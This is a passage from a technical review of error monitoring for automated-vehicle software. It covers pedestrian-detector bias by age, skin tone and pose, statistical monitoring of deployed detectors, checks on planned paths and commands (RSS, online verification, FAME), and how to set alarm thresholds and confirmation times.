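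They also repeated the comparison with only 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the adults, and the gap remained. This was to be expected, because removing adults at random does not change the share of adults that a detector misses. The repeated comparison gives no evidence about whether having too few children in the training data caused the gap.

### Darkness, rain and skin tone

In the test by Li and colleagues, darkness raised the detectors' average miss rate from 19% to 38% for adults and from 41% to 63% for children. By day, the detectors missed about 17% of both women and men, but at night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men. This night-time difference was statistically significant for six of the eight detectors.

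Some of the results for particular conditions depend on very few people. The published percentages imply only 71 children in the night images and probably 20 in the rain. The average age gap was slightly larger in the rain, at 21.6 points compared with 21.3, but Li and colleagues write that rain may reduce bias because three detectors no longer had a significant gap. With 20 children, chance alone can shift a miss rate by about 20 points, so a real gap can easily fail a significance test. The age gap was also nearly the same at the highest contrast (18.1 points) as at the lowest (18.3), which is weak support for their suggestion that image software could reduce bias by raising contrast.

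The evidence on skin tone is much weaker than the evidence on age. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) tested eight detectors on images from BDD100K. When a predicted box had to overlap the true box by at least 0.75, average precision was 67.1% for people with lighter skin and 55.9% for people with darker skin. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the figures were 92.0% and 91.4%. The detectors apparently found both groups about equally often but placed the boxes less accurately around people with darker skin.

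The test set contained 387 people with lighter skin and 100 with darker skin. Wilson and colleagues calculate that the figure for the smaller group could be wrong by 17 points, which is more than the gap itself. To confirm a gap of 5 points, they would have needed about 12,000 people with lighter skin and 4,000 with darker skin. The gap appeared with every detector they tried, which they argue makes it credible, but all eight were tested on the same 100 people, so this is weaker support than eight separate samples would give. The gap reversed in the night images, which included only 15 people with darker skin.

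Li and colleagues later found no overall difference. The detectors they tested missed 30.2% of people with lighter skin and 29.7% of people with darker skin, and three detectors missed significantly more people with lighter skin. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Li and colleagues counted boxes at the 0.5 overlap limit, where Wilson and colleagues had also found almost no gap. The studies are also not fully independent. Li and colleagues used existing skin-tone labels for 2,724 and 789 people, the same numbers that Wilson and colleagues had labelled in another part of BDD100K. Those labels cover only people with boxes of at least 10,000 pixels, so neither study shows how detectors perform on distant pedestrians.

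Later papers have not always been careful in reporting this. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* says Li and colleagues found that detectors miss people with darker skin more often, but that does not match the current version of their paper.

Wilson and colleagues also tried to reduce the gap by training a detector with three times the normal weight on errors involving people with darker skin. At the strict limit, average precision rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for this group and from 59.8% to 63.4% for people with lighter skin. The gap narrowed only slightly, from 6.3 to 5.1 percentage points.

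### Posture and hidden legs

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) examined how pose affects detection, using 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities and again eight detectors. The detectors more often missed people who had their legs together, had straight elbows or were seen from the side. These differences kept the same direction when boxes shorter than 110 pixels were excluded, so small size does not explain them. The side view matters most for safety because people crossing the road usually appear that way.

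Detectors missed pedestrians much more often when their legs were hidden. With one detector, ALFNet at a score threshold of 0.5, the miss rate was about 32 percentage points higher when the left ankle was hidden than when it was visible. For a hidden nose, the difference was about 4 points. This shows that a parked car between the camera and the pedestrian is a serious problem. It doesn't prove that detectors rely on ankles, because whatever hides an ankle often hides the whole leg.

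In a dataset this large, even trivial differences become statistically significant. With about 97,000 people in each group, miss rates of 10.0% and 10.5% would differ significantly, although the difference hardly matters. Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's h, which measures the size of a difference regardless of the number of cases:

h = 2 × (arcsin √p₁ − arcsin √p₂)

Cohen's h is 0.02 for rates of 10.5% and 10.0%. Khoshkdahan and colleagues highlight values of 0.6 or more as high impact. In the results of Li and colleagues, Faster R-CNN missed 26.1% of children and 5.2% of adults, which gives an h of 0.61.

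### Why group comparisons need a fleet

Detecting a difference between 95% recall in one group and 90% in another takes about 435 labelled people in each group, for a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. If there are enough recordings of the common group to know its recall almost exactly, about 185 people from the rare group are enough.

Even 185 examples are hard to collect for rare road users. If one pedestrian in 500 uses a wheelchair, finding 185 wheelchair users means looking through more than 90,000 pedestrians. If a type of vehicle makes up one in 10,000, finding 185 of them means looking through 1.85 million vehicles. Li et al. and Khoshkdahan et al. studied only pedestrians, and Li et al. left out disability because annotators could not identify it consistently in images from a vehicle. The suspicion that error rates are higher for wheelchair users and rare vehicles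 is therefore based mostly on their scarcity in training data.

One car cannot collect so many cases in a reasonable time, but a manufacturer can collect recordings from a whole fleet and have people label them. If cars upload only scenes in which the network detected a wheelchair user, however, the sample contains no misses and recall looks perfect. Some recordings therefore have to come from random moments, or from moments when another sensor reported an object that the network did not.

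Such a programme is also partly a duty. As O'Brien (2025), in *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications*, summarises ISO/PAS 8800, manufacturers must identify and evaluate safety-related events in the field and take measures where necessary. O'Brien, an engineer at the certification company exida, also gives a formula that is useful for comparing fleets:

overall failure rate = sum over all conditions of (failure rate in the condition × share of driving in it)

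Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night. The same detector misses 2.8% overall in a fleet that meets 10% of its pedestrians at night, and 5.2% in a fleet that meets 40% of them at night. A group of people who are mostly out after dark can have a higher miss rate for the same reason, so engineers should compare groups within each condition before attributing the difference to the network.

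### Searching for weak subgroups

Engineers can only compare groups they have thought of, such as wheelchair users, but an automated search can find others. If the labelled objects have attributes, such as posture, clothing and weather, a program can calculate the miss rate for every combination and list the highest. ISO/IEC notes that groups at risk can emerge where several groups intersect, for example children in the rain at night.

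Attributes are expensive to label by hand, but software can derive some of them. Khoshkdahan and colleagues did this from the marked positions of 17 joints. They classified a person's legs as apart if, for instance, at least one knee was bent by more than 12 degrees, and they counted an elbow as bent at 90 degrees or more. In another approach, which needs no attributes, a program groups objects for which a network produces similar internal values and calculates the miss rate in each group. Someone then examines the groups with the highest miss rates to see what their members have in common, though they may share nothing meaningful.

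Testing many groups for higher error rates will flag some by chance. Ten attributes with two values each give 20 groups defined by one attribute, 180 defined by two and 960 defined by three. If none of these 1,160 groups had a higher error rate, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would still flag about 58 of them.

The worst group also looks worse than it is. If 100 groups of 100 people each have a true miss rate of 10%, the highest measured rate will be about 18% by chance. A sensible precaution is to search for the worst group in one half of the recordings and confirm the result in the other half. This halves the data for each step, so a small group may have too few members for either.

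### Sequential tests on deployed models

A fleet delivers new labels every week, and testing them every week also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, twenty independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one.

Sequential tests keep the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit, however often someone checks the results. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), Podkopaev and Ramdas developed such a test for any measure of error. It does not flag harmless changes, such as a new city in which the detector works as well as before.

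The test first needs an upper limit for the error rate before release, because that rate comes from a finite sample. A simple version is:

upper limit = measured rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of labelled cases and δ is the permitted chance that the upper limit is too low. If a detector missed 8% of 1,000 people, the upper limit is 11.9% for a δ of 5%. After release, the test calculates a lower limit for the average error rate so far and raises an alarm when this lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus a tolerance. With a tolerance of 3 percentage points, the deployed detector would have to miss clearly more than 14.9% of people to trigger the alarm. If it had missed 8% of 10,000 people before release, that threshold would be 12.2%.

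*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the need for hand-labelling by using a second model to label the remaining cases automatically. A small hand-labelled sample corrects the second model's errors. For example, suppose the second model estimates that the detector misses 6% of people in a large set of recordings. In the hand-labelled sample, its estimate is 7%, but the true figure is 10%. The corrected estimate for the large set is 6 + (10 − 7) = 9%. The correction works even if the second model is poor, though a poor model does little to reduce the hand-labelling needed.

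In the main image test, each time step brought one labelled and 15 unlabelled pictures, with noise gradually increasing over time. The true error rate crossed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method that used only labels did so at about step 800. A third method, which used no labels, raised no alarm during the test.

The new method's gain is useful but modest, and its delay would be longer in a safety application. Zhang and colleagues allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 25% by default, and a stricter limit would increase the delay. They tested the method on images of everyday objects, language models and radio signals, but not on driving.

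These tests also react slowly to a late fault, because they average the error rate from the start. If a detector misses 8% of people in the first 10,000 cases and 20% afterwards, the average takes about 3,300 more cases to pass 11%. A CUSUM on labelled errors would respond sooner because it resets.

### Estimating errors without labels

Fleets produce far more recordings than people can label, so a test that needs no labels would be very useful. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou et al., 2024) presents one that aims to raise an alarm only when a change in the data increases the model's errors. Zhang and colleagues object that such methods replace the missing labels with the model's own predictions. The methods' guarantees therefore depend on hard-to-verify assumptions about the model's calibration. Calibration often worsens in new conditions, which is when engineers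 most need the test.

Labelling a few outputs can settle questions that no number of unlabelled outputs could. In the example with 22% flagged candidates, about 16 of 20 randomly chosen flagged candidates would be pedestrians if the street had become busier, and about 8 if the false-positive rate had risen. Falling recall is harder to detect by labelling flagged candidates. When recall drops to 47.5% in a street with twice as many pedestrians, 70% of the flagged candidates are correct, compared with 67% before. The missed pedestrians are among the candidates that the detector did not flag, so people have to label some of those as well. About 12 in 100 of them would be pedestrians, compared with about 1 in 100 before.

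## Checks on planned paths and control commands

Missing a pedestrian or misjudging a van's position causes harm only when it affects how the car drives. A monitor can therefore also check the planned path and the steering, braking and acceleration commands that follow from it. Hodge and colleagues include unsafe plans among the outputs that monitoring should identify.

Limits are easier to set for decisions than for perception outputs. Engineers know how sharply their car can turn and how hard it can brake, and traffic law sets speed limits and rules for keeping distance, but nobody can state in advance which objects a camera image should contain. Decisions also have fewer values to check. A path that covers the next five seconds in quarter-second steps has about 20 points, each with a position, speed, acceleration and heading.

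These limits show whether the car can drive a path and whether it may. Whether the path is clear still depends on perception.

### Limits on steering and braking

A fixed limit on the steering angle is of little use, because the same angle can be harmless at one speed and dangerous at another. Two formulas connect them:

curvature = tan(steering angle) / wheelbase

sideways acceleration = speed² × curvature

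The largest safe steering angle depends on the car's speed. For a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres, a steering angle of 5 degrees gives a turn with a radius of 32 metres. At 5 metres per second in a car park, the sideways acceleration is 0.8 metres per second squared. At 25 metres per second it would be 19.5, about twice what ordinary tyres can provide on a dry road, so the car would skid. If engineers limit sideways acceleration to 3 metres per second squared, the largest angle allowed at 25 metres per second is about 0.8 degrees.

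A second check limits how fast a command can change. Suppose the steering command at 25 metres per second alternates between 0.7 degrees left and 0.7 degrees right every 50 milliseconds. Each value passes the first check, but the angle changes by 28 degrees per second, which no sensible manoeuvre at that speed requires.

Rate limits on braking need more care, because a real emergency also starts with a sudden jump in requested braking. Such a limit was one reason the Uber car in Tempe could not have reached emergency braking in time. A monitor can instead let braking build up quickly but limit how much speed the car loses to a request that no other source confirms. For example, braking at 8 metres per second squared for 0.3 seconds reduces speed by less than 9 km/h.

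The monitor in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (Moller, Neher and colleagues, 2025) checks every point of a planned path against limits on acceleration, curvature, the rate at which curvature changes and the rate at which the car turns. Above a certain speed, the acceleration limit is inversely proportional to speed. For example, if the limit is 4 metres per second squared at speeds up to 10 metres per second, it falls to 1.6 metres per second squared at 25 metres per second.

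The curvature limit depends only on the maximum steering angle. With a maximum angle of 35 degrees and a wheelbase of 2.8 metres, the monitor would accept a turn with a radius of 4 metres even at 50 km/h, which would require an impossible sideways acceleration of 48 metres per second squared. Moller and colleagues include sideways acceleration only in a cost score, along with departures from the desired route and speed. This score can rank possible paths, but a separate hard limit on sideways acceleration would be safer.

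Their monitor also raises an alarm if no valid path arrives within a time limit. They cite a benchmark of 100 milliseconds for an automated vehicle's response, during which a car at 25 metres per second travels 2.5 metres. The monitor runs on its own processor, so a crash of the main computer doesn't stop it. Each check there took 1.10 milliseconds on average and 1.20 at most. A much faster desktop processor averaged 0.17 milliseconds, but its slowest check took 1.53. The slower processor is the better choice for a monitor because its worst-case time is easier to predict.

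These tests used prerecorded paths and measured mainly computing time. The monitor did not yet check for obstacles, and its fallback was unfinished.

### Layered monitoring of engines and motors

Carmakers faced a similar problem when electronic throttles replaced the cable between the accelerator pedal and the engine, because a software error could now make a car accelerate on its own. German manufacturers agreed on a common three-level solution, known as the EGAS monitoring concept.

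The first level controls the engine. The second level calculates the highest torque appropriate for the pedal position, estimates the torque the engine is producing and intervenes if the estimate exceeds that limit. For example, an estimate of 150 newton metres against a limit of 80 indicates a fault, whatever its cause. The third level checks the processor. A separate chip regularly sends the processor test questions and can cut power to the throttle if the answers are wrong or late.

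The second level is simple because it calculates only an upper limit on torque and leaves the first level to calculate the best value. Engineers can apply the same idea to a planner based on machine learning, but the safe reaction is harder to transfer. When an engine loses torque, the driver can still steer and brake. If an automated vehicle's monitor switches off the planner, another system has to take over both tasks.

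In *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control*, Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) describe electric motor control in which a neural network replaces a sensor by estimating the rotor's angle from currents and voltages. They divide monitoring differently from EGAS. Component-level monitors check for unusual inputs and low confidence. System-level monitors compare the network's output with expected behaviour and can switch to a backup controller or simple rules. At the vehicle level, software keeps the car within its approved operating conditions and coordinates the change to a safe mode.

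Scholz and colleagues set a tolerance of 3 degrees for the angle and tested four detectors of unusual inputs. None reliably detected all the disturbances that made the network inaccurate, such as a constant offset in the measured currents. They suggest system-level sanity checks for some of these disturbances.

The network outputs the sine and cosine of the angle, whose squares must add up to 1, so a monitor could reject values such as 0.6 and 0.3. This check would not detect an estimated angle that is always 10 degrees too large, because the squares of its sine and cosine still add up to 1.

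### A minimum following distance

A path can respect every limit on steering and braking and still bring the car too close to the one ahead. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which includes a formula for the minimum gap. All three worked at Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and automated-driving systems. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the formula is:

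d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + ρ × a)² / (2 × b_r) − v_f² / (2 × b_f)

The symbols have these meanings:

- d is the minimum gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car. If the result is negative, d is zero.
- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the highest acceleration of the rear car during the response time.
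- b_r is the weakest braking the rear car will apply after that.
- b_f is the strongest braking expected of the front car.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, assuming the worst case in which it is still accelerating. The third term is the rear car's braking distance, and the last is the front car's.

Suppose both cars travel at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during its 0.5-second response time, then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, while the front car brakes at 8. The minimum gap is 12.5 + 0.25 + 84.5 − 39.1 = 58.2 metres, or about 2.3 seconds of driving at the initial speed.

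The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 58 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 78 m |
| Rear car also brakes at 8 m/s² | 16 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 97 m |

If engineers assume that the front car can brake extremely hard, the rear car has to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would prevent a normal flow of traffic. If engineers assume gentler braking, a front car that brakes harder than assumed can cause a collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values because the values determine what one road user may assume about another.

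When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must stay within the permitted acceleration during the response time, then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that follows this rule never hits the car ahead, provided the front car does not reverse or brake harder than assumed. With several vehicles nearby, the software calculates the acceleration permitted with respect to each one and applies the lowest, which keeps the calculation quick.

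Two cars driving towards each other both need room to stop. At 14 metres per second each, with the same response time and with acceleration and braking of 4 metres per second squared, they need 71 metres between them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) expresses the rules for both directions as formal models with safety theorems.

A monitor can use the formula to reject a path that leaves too small a gap, but the proof holds only if the measured distances and speeds are correct. Suppose the true gap in the example is 55 metres and the perception system reports 60, perhaps because of a tilted camera. The monitor accepts the path because 60 is more than the required 58.2. If the front car then brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the rear car responds exactly as assumed, they collide at about 18 km/h.

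An error in speed has a similar effect. If the perception system estimates the front car's speed as 26 metres per second instead of 25, the calculated minimum falls to 55 metres. Engineers can add a margin for such errors, for example by requiring 64 metres when the distance may be wrong by up to 5 metres. No margin helps if the perception system misses the front car, because there is no object to keep a distance from. The monitor therefore needs its own source of data, such as a radar or a separate obstacle detector.

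### Pairing a complex planner with a simple checker

A planner must balance progress, comfort and the likely behaviour of other road users, which usually makes it too complex to prove safe. Many designs therefore add a much simpler monitor, often called a checker, and a fallback path. Developers can then update the planner often, or use machine learning in it, without changing the checker.

ISO 26262 supports this division of work. It grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most demanding level, and lets developers divide a requirement between independent components. Moller and colleagues use this rule to pair a planner that cannot meet the standard with a monitor that can. Their argument depends on the monitor being independent, but their design assumes that the main driving software supplies the list of surrounding objects. Any obstacle check that uses this list would inherit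 its errors.

If the checker rejects a path, the car needs another one already known to be safe. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) requires every component that plans a manoeuvre to produce both a planned path and a fail-safe path. One check confirms that the car can drive the planned path and that the path obeys traffic rules. Another tests whether the fail-safe path stays collision-free under worst-case assumptions about other road users. The planned path does not have to pass this second test, so the car can drive normally as long as the fail-safe path passes.

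The method in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) keeps the last verified fail-safe path in reserve. The car starts in a safe state with such a path. At each planning step, it may follow a new path only if a fail-safe path will still exist at the next step. If the planner finds no such new path, the car follows the one in reserve. Safety therefore carries over from each step to the next, as in a proof by induction.

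A fail-safe path that brakes gently is comfortable but can make the car overcautious, because other road users have more time to get in its way. A car travelling at 15 metres per second takes 7.5 seconds to stop if it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, 3.75 seconds at 4 and 1.9 seconds at 8. A pedestrian walking at up to 2 metres per second could cover 15, 7.5 or 3.8 metres in those times. The 2018 paper used 4 metres per second squared as a compromise.

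### Verifying that a safe stop remains possible

Online verification runs this kind of check continuously during the drive. Its goal in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* is "legal safety", which means the automated vehicle never causes an accident as long as other road users obey traffic rules.

Pek and Althoff built and tested such a system in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*. Their software first calculates every place that each object could reach without breaking traffic rules. It then finds the last moment at which the car can leave its planned path and still avoid all these places. Finally, it plans a fail-safe path that starts at that moment and ends in a state where the car can safely remain, such as a standstill.

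Suppose a car at 50 km/h approaches a stationary obstacle 75 metres ahead. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking of 4 m/s², it needs about 28 metres to stop, so it can follow its planned path for another 3.4 seconds. If the planner steers around the obstacle before then, the car never uses the fail-safe path. If no new path passes the check, the car starts to brake after the 3.4 seconds.

Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW, which avoided collisions in all of them. In one, they used a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and swerved from side to side. The planner accelerated to about 36 km/h without reacting to a foam dummy of a car in the lane, so the verification system took over and stopped the BMW directly in front of the dummy. In another experiment, a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder.

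These results show that the check can protect a car from a very bad planner, but they depend on perception. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it enters the field of view. They also set a pedestrian's top speed at 2 metres per second. A running child is faster and could reach a place that the software considers unreachable.

They criticise RSS for assuming that other road users follow common-sense rules. Their own guarantee is similarly limited because it covers only legal behaviour, although their prediction software can adapt when it detects a road user breaking the rules.

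How often would such a system intervene in ordinary traffic? Pek and Althoff recorded four drives on a 17-kilometre route near Munich during the afternoon commute. A person drove, and the software checked the driver's inputs afterwards. They published the results of the drive with the most interventions, in which 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64%) failed. They examined every case by hand, and their percentages correspond to these numbers:

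| Reason for the failed check | Cases | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Justified |
| Uncertain information about the surroundings | 18 | Justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Justified |
| Prediction did not include right-of-way rules | 33 | Unjustified |
| Software failed to calculate a fail-safe path | 14 | Unjustified |
| Vehicle ahead left the mapped area to park | 7 | Unjustified |

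The 1.64% still means frequent failures, because the software runs several checks per second. The 54 unjustified failures in a drive of about 23 minutes amount to one every 26 seconds on average, though some belonged to the same situation. The 18 cases of uncertain information are also debatable. Intervening may have been the right response to poor data, but this does not show that the car was in danger.

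Most interventions would have been brief. The longest unjustified one lasted 1.75 seconds and would have reduced the car's speed by 30%. Pek and Althoff think passengers would not have noticed this immediately, but at the average speed of the drives it means braking at about 2 metres per second squared, which most passengers would probably notice. Adding right-of-way rules would remove the largest group of unjustified interventions, so the rate could fall considerably. The rate might still differ under automated control, because a planner can learn to keep a longer distance than a commuter does, or may make mistakes that a person would not.

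### Formal rules and the FAME monitor

The checks above implement their rules in custom software. Engineers can instead write each rule in temporal logic, as they do for object lists, and generate the monitor from it. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) do this with the Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment (FAME), which uses Signal Temporal Logic, a version designed for measured values such as distance, speed and confidence.

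For example, Yang and Wang mention the requirement that the car must brake within 100 milliseconds of detecting a hazard. As a formula, this is:

G( hazard ⇒ F[0, 0.1] braking )

G means "always", and F[0, 0.1] means "at some moment within the next 0.1 seconds". The generated monitor produces an alarm and a margin, which is the distance from the limit. For example, if a rule requires a score above 0.8 and the score is 0.85, the margin is 0.05. The margin lets the monitor also detect when an output is getting close to breaking the rule.

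Yang and Wang tested FAME on pedestrian detection and did not apply it to paths or commands. In a driving simulator, the detector YOLOv4 had to give every pedestrian within 30 metres a score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. They ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector failed in 31 of the difficult runs, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures (93.5%). It raised no false alarms in the ordinary runs and used less than 0.1% of the detector's computing time.

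In one failure, low sun blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds and the detector missed a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. The monitor raised an alarm because a tracked pedestrian close to the car had vanished without leaving the area.

A high detection rate was to be expected, because Yang and Wang logged a failure whenever the detector broke the same rule that the monitor checks. The rate does not show how many dangerous errors would not break the rule. With only 31 failures, the true rate could also be anywhere between about 79% and 99%.

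In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector misclassified the pedestrian with high confidence, for example as a "statue". Yang and Wang propose a new rule that a real pedestrian must never be classified as a "statue". A monitor on the road could not check this rule without another source to identify real pedestrians.

The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate could be as high as 3.6% per ordinary run. If each run lasted one minute, that would be about two false alarms per hour. They do not report false alarms for the 69 difficult runs without a failure, where a monitor would be more likely to raise them.

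Formal rules are probably easier to use for commands than for perception, because a car can measure its own braking directly but cannot measure whether an object classified as a statue is a person. However, a formal check still depends on engineers choosing a good rule, and the braking rule above does nothing if the perception system never reports the hazard.

### Networks that produce the path directly

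An end-to-end network turns sensor data directly into a path or commands. Limits on steering, braking and timing still work for such a network because checking them requires only the path and the car's own motion. A monitor can also compare successive paths. If one path passes a parked van on the left and the next, a tenth of a second later, passes it on the right, the network may be about to steer into the van.

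The distance formula and online verification no longer work on their own, because both need to know where other road users are. Developers can add a branch to the network that outputs an object list. The branch needs little extra computation because it uses the same internal values as the path, but both can then miss the same pedestrian, and a monitor using the list could not detect this error. The branch may also report a pedestrian correctly while the path still leads towards her, because the network does not necessarily use the list to plan. The monitor could detect this error by comparing the path with the list.

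Comparing the paths of two networks is also less useful than comparing two object lists, because there can be several good ways to drive, whereas an object is either there or not. If one network passes an obstacle 1.5 metres to the left and another passes it 1.5 metres to the right, the paths are 3 metres apart and both may be safe, but their average leads into the obstacle.

The most independent option is to give the checker its own perception system, such as the geometric lidar algorithm that Bansal and colleagues used to find missed obstacles. The checker then tests whether the path planned by the end-to-end model crosses an obstacle.

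The main argument for such a checker is that it does not depend on how the network works. Moller and colleagues treat the planner as a black box, and Pek and Althoff write that their method works with any planned path, including one from machine learning. Their experiment with the deliberately bad planner supports this. Developers could therefore retrain the network without having to prove the checker correct again. However, neither team tested its system with an end-to-end network.

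One objection is that a separate perception system brings back much of the cost and complexity that end-to-end designs are meant to avoid. The checker may also have poorer perception than the network it checks. A network trained on many hours of driving may have learned to continue through a cloud of steam, while a lidar algorithm may treat the steam as an obstacle and reject a good path. A simple obstacle detector would reduce both cost and complexity, but it covers only collisions. A path through a red light at a steady 50 km/h can satisfy every limit on steering, acceleration and distance, so the checker would also need a reliable traffic-light detector.

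A checker that strictly enforces traffic rules can leave the car stuck. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, a careful driver may cross a solid line to pass it, but the checker would reject that path. Engineers can add exceptions, but each one makes the checker more complex and harder to verify.

The car also needs a path to follow after the checker rejects one. A conventional planner can generate an alternative, but an end-to-end network may produce nearly the same path again from nearly the same image. The checker therefore needs its own fail-safe path, prepared before the rejection. Even a simple stop within the lane requires the lane's position, and if that comes from the network whose path was rejected, the fallback may repeat the error.

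## Alarm thresholds, confirmation time and the vehicle's reaction

An error monitor makes a car safer only if the car reacts in time. Reacting to a false alarm does harm, because other drivers don't expect a car to brake when the road ahead is clear. Engineers therefore have to decide how much confidence an alarm requires, how long the monitor may take to confirm an error and how drastic the car's reaction should be.

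### Setting a threshold from the two harms

The rule that Taylor and colleagues derived for keeping low-scoring boxes can be adapted to alarms by weighing the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a missed error. If a monitor estimates that an output is wrong with probability p, the car should react when:

p > harm of a false alarm / (harm of a false alarm + harm of a missed error)

To take an illustrative example, let a missed error do 100 units of harm on average:

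| Reaction | Harm if the alarm is false | React if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Longer following distance | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| Gentle slowdown | 2 | 2% |
| Hard braking on a busy motorway | 50 | 33% |

A monitor therefore needs a separate threshold for each reaction. The formula assumes that the reaction prevents all the harm, but a longer following distance often won't. The values assigned to the harms are also rough judgements, since nobody can say exactly how many needless slowdowns are as bad as one collision.

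The harm of a missed error also depends on the situation. Ferreira and colleagues cite a finding by Dreossi and colleagues that an obstacle detector's errors endanger a car only at certain speeds and distances. They also describe an emergency braking system that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle. If it stopped for every object, the car would be of little use. A threshold that varies with speed, distance and class is therefore better than a fixed one, although it takes more work to test.

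### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 frame in 1,000 is wrong, and a check catches 95% of the wrong frames but also flags 1% of the correct ones. In a million frames, 1,000 are wrong and the check catches 950 of them. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 correct frames. Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms, about 9%, are real.

With the illustrative harms above, a 9% probability justifies a gentle slowdown but is far too low to justify hard braking. Even the slowdown is questionable, because the formula treats each alarm separately. At 10 frames per second, the check raises a false alarm about every ten seconds. If the car slowed for five seconds each time, it would spend roughly 40% of the drive going slower than necessary.

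For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1% without reducing the detection rate. Raising the threshold normally reduces both, as the curve of errors against accepted outputs shows.

A monitor tested on recordings with many errors can look better than it would in traffic. Yatbaz and colleagues tested their lidar monitor, TRIM, on frames of which 15% contained an error. When it caught 95% of the errors, almost one alarm in five was correct. If only 1 frame in 1,000 contained an error, and the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about one alarm in 800 would be correct.

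### Confirmation over several frames

A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting until several frames agree. Suppose it raises an alarm only if it flags at least three of the last five frames. If each correct frame had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the probability of three or more in a window of five would be:

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

That is about 1 window in 100,000. The car would have a false alarm about once in five hours of driving instead of every ten seconds. Detection would also improve. If the check had an independent 95% chance of catching an error in each frame, an error lasting five frames would trigger an alarm 99.9% of the time.

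Confirmation delays the alarm by at least three frames. At 10 frames per second, that is 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 30 metres per second travels 9 metres. The monitor also raises no alarm for errors that last only one or two frames, which is usually acceptable because tracking software can bridge such a short gap.

However, successive frames are not independent. A shadow on the road or a person with an unusual outline can cause a false flag in every frame for a second or more. Suppose a tenth of the false flags, affecting 0.1% of frames, come from such lasting causes. Waiting for three flags removes hardly any of these, so the false-alarm rate per window is about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the rate calculated for independent flags.

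If 1 window in 1,000 contains a real, lasting error, about 99% of confirmed alarms would be real with independent false flags. When false flags with lasting causes are included, only about half are real. Correlation can also limit the detection rate. If the check misses 5% of errors because it can't recognise them, it will miss them in all five frames, so detection stays at 95%.

A faster camera doesn't solve this problem. At 30 frames per second, three frames take only 0.1 seconds, so they are even more alike. Confirmation is more useful from a source that fails for different reasons, such as a radar that the shadow does not affect. Engineers should also count confirmed false alarms in recordings instead of calculating their number from the rate per frame.

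### The fault-tolerant time interval

The fault-tolerant time interval limits how long the monitor can wait. It is the time between when a fault occurs and when it can cause a dangerous event if nothing intervenes. Detection, confirmation and reaction must all fit inside it.

The interval begins when the fault occurs, even if the monitor detects it later. For a missed object, it begins when the network should first have reported the object, so its length depends on the object's distance and the car's speed. A car travelling at 30 metres per second has 3.3 seconds before it reaches a broken-down van 100 metres ahead. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 14 metres per second (50 km/h), the car has 1.4 seconds.

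Because a braking car takes longer to cover the same ground, it is easier to divide up the distance than the time. In this illustrative budget, the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared:

| Step | Van 100 m ahead | Pedestrian 20 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, 0.1 s | 3 m | 1.4 m |
| Confirmation, 0.3 s | 9 m | 4.2 m |
| Delay before the brakes take hold, 0.2 s | 6 m | 2.8 m |
| Braking to a stop | 56.25 m | 12.25 m |
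| Total | 74.25 m | 20.65 m |

The car stops well before the van but hits the pedestrian at about 12 km/h. If the monitor required flags in two of three frames, the car would stop after 19.25 metres and miss her. But even if the flags are independent, that rule produces false alarms in 30 times as many windows. A single confirmation rule for every situation is therefore a poor choice. The monitor could wait longer for distant objects and accept weaker evidence for near ones.

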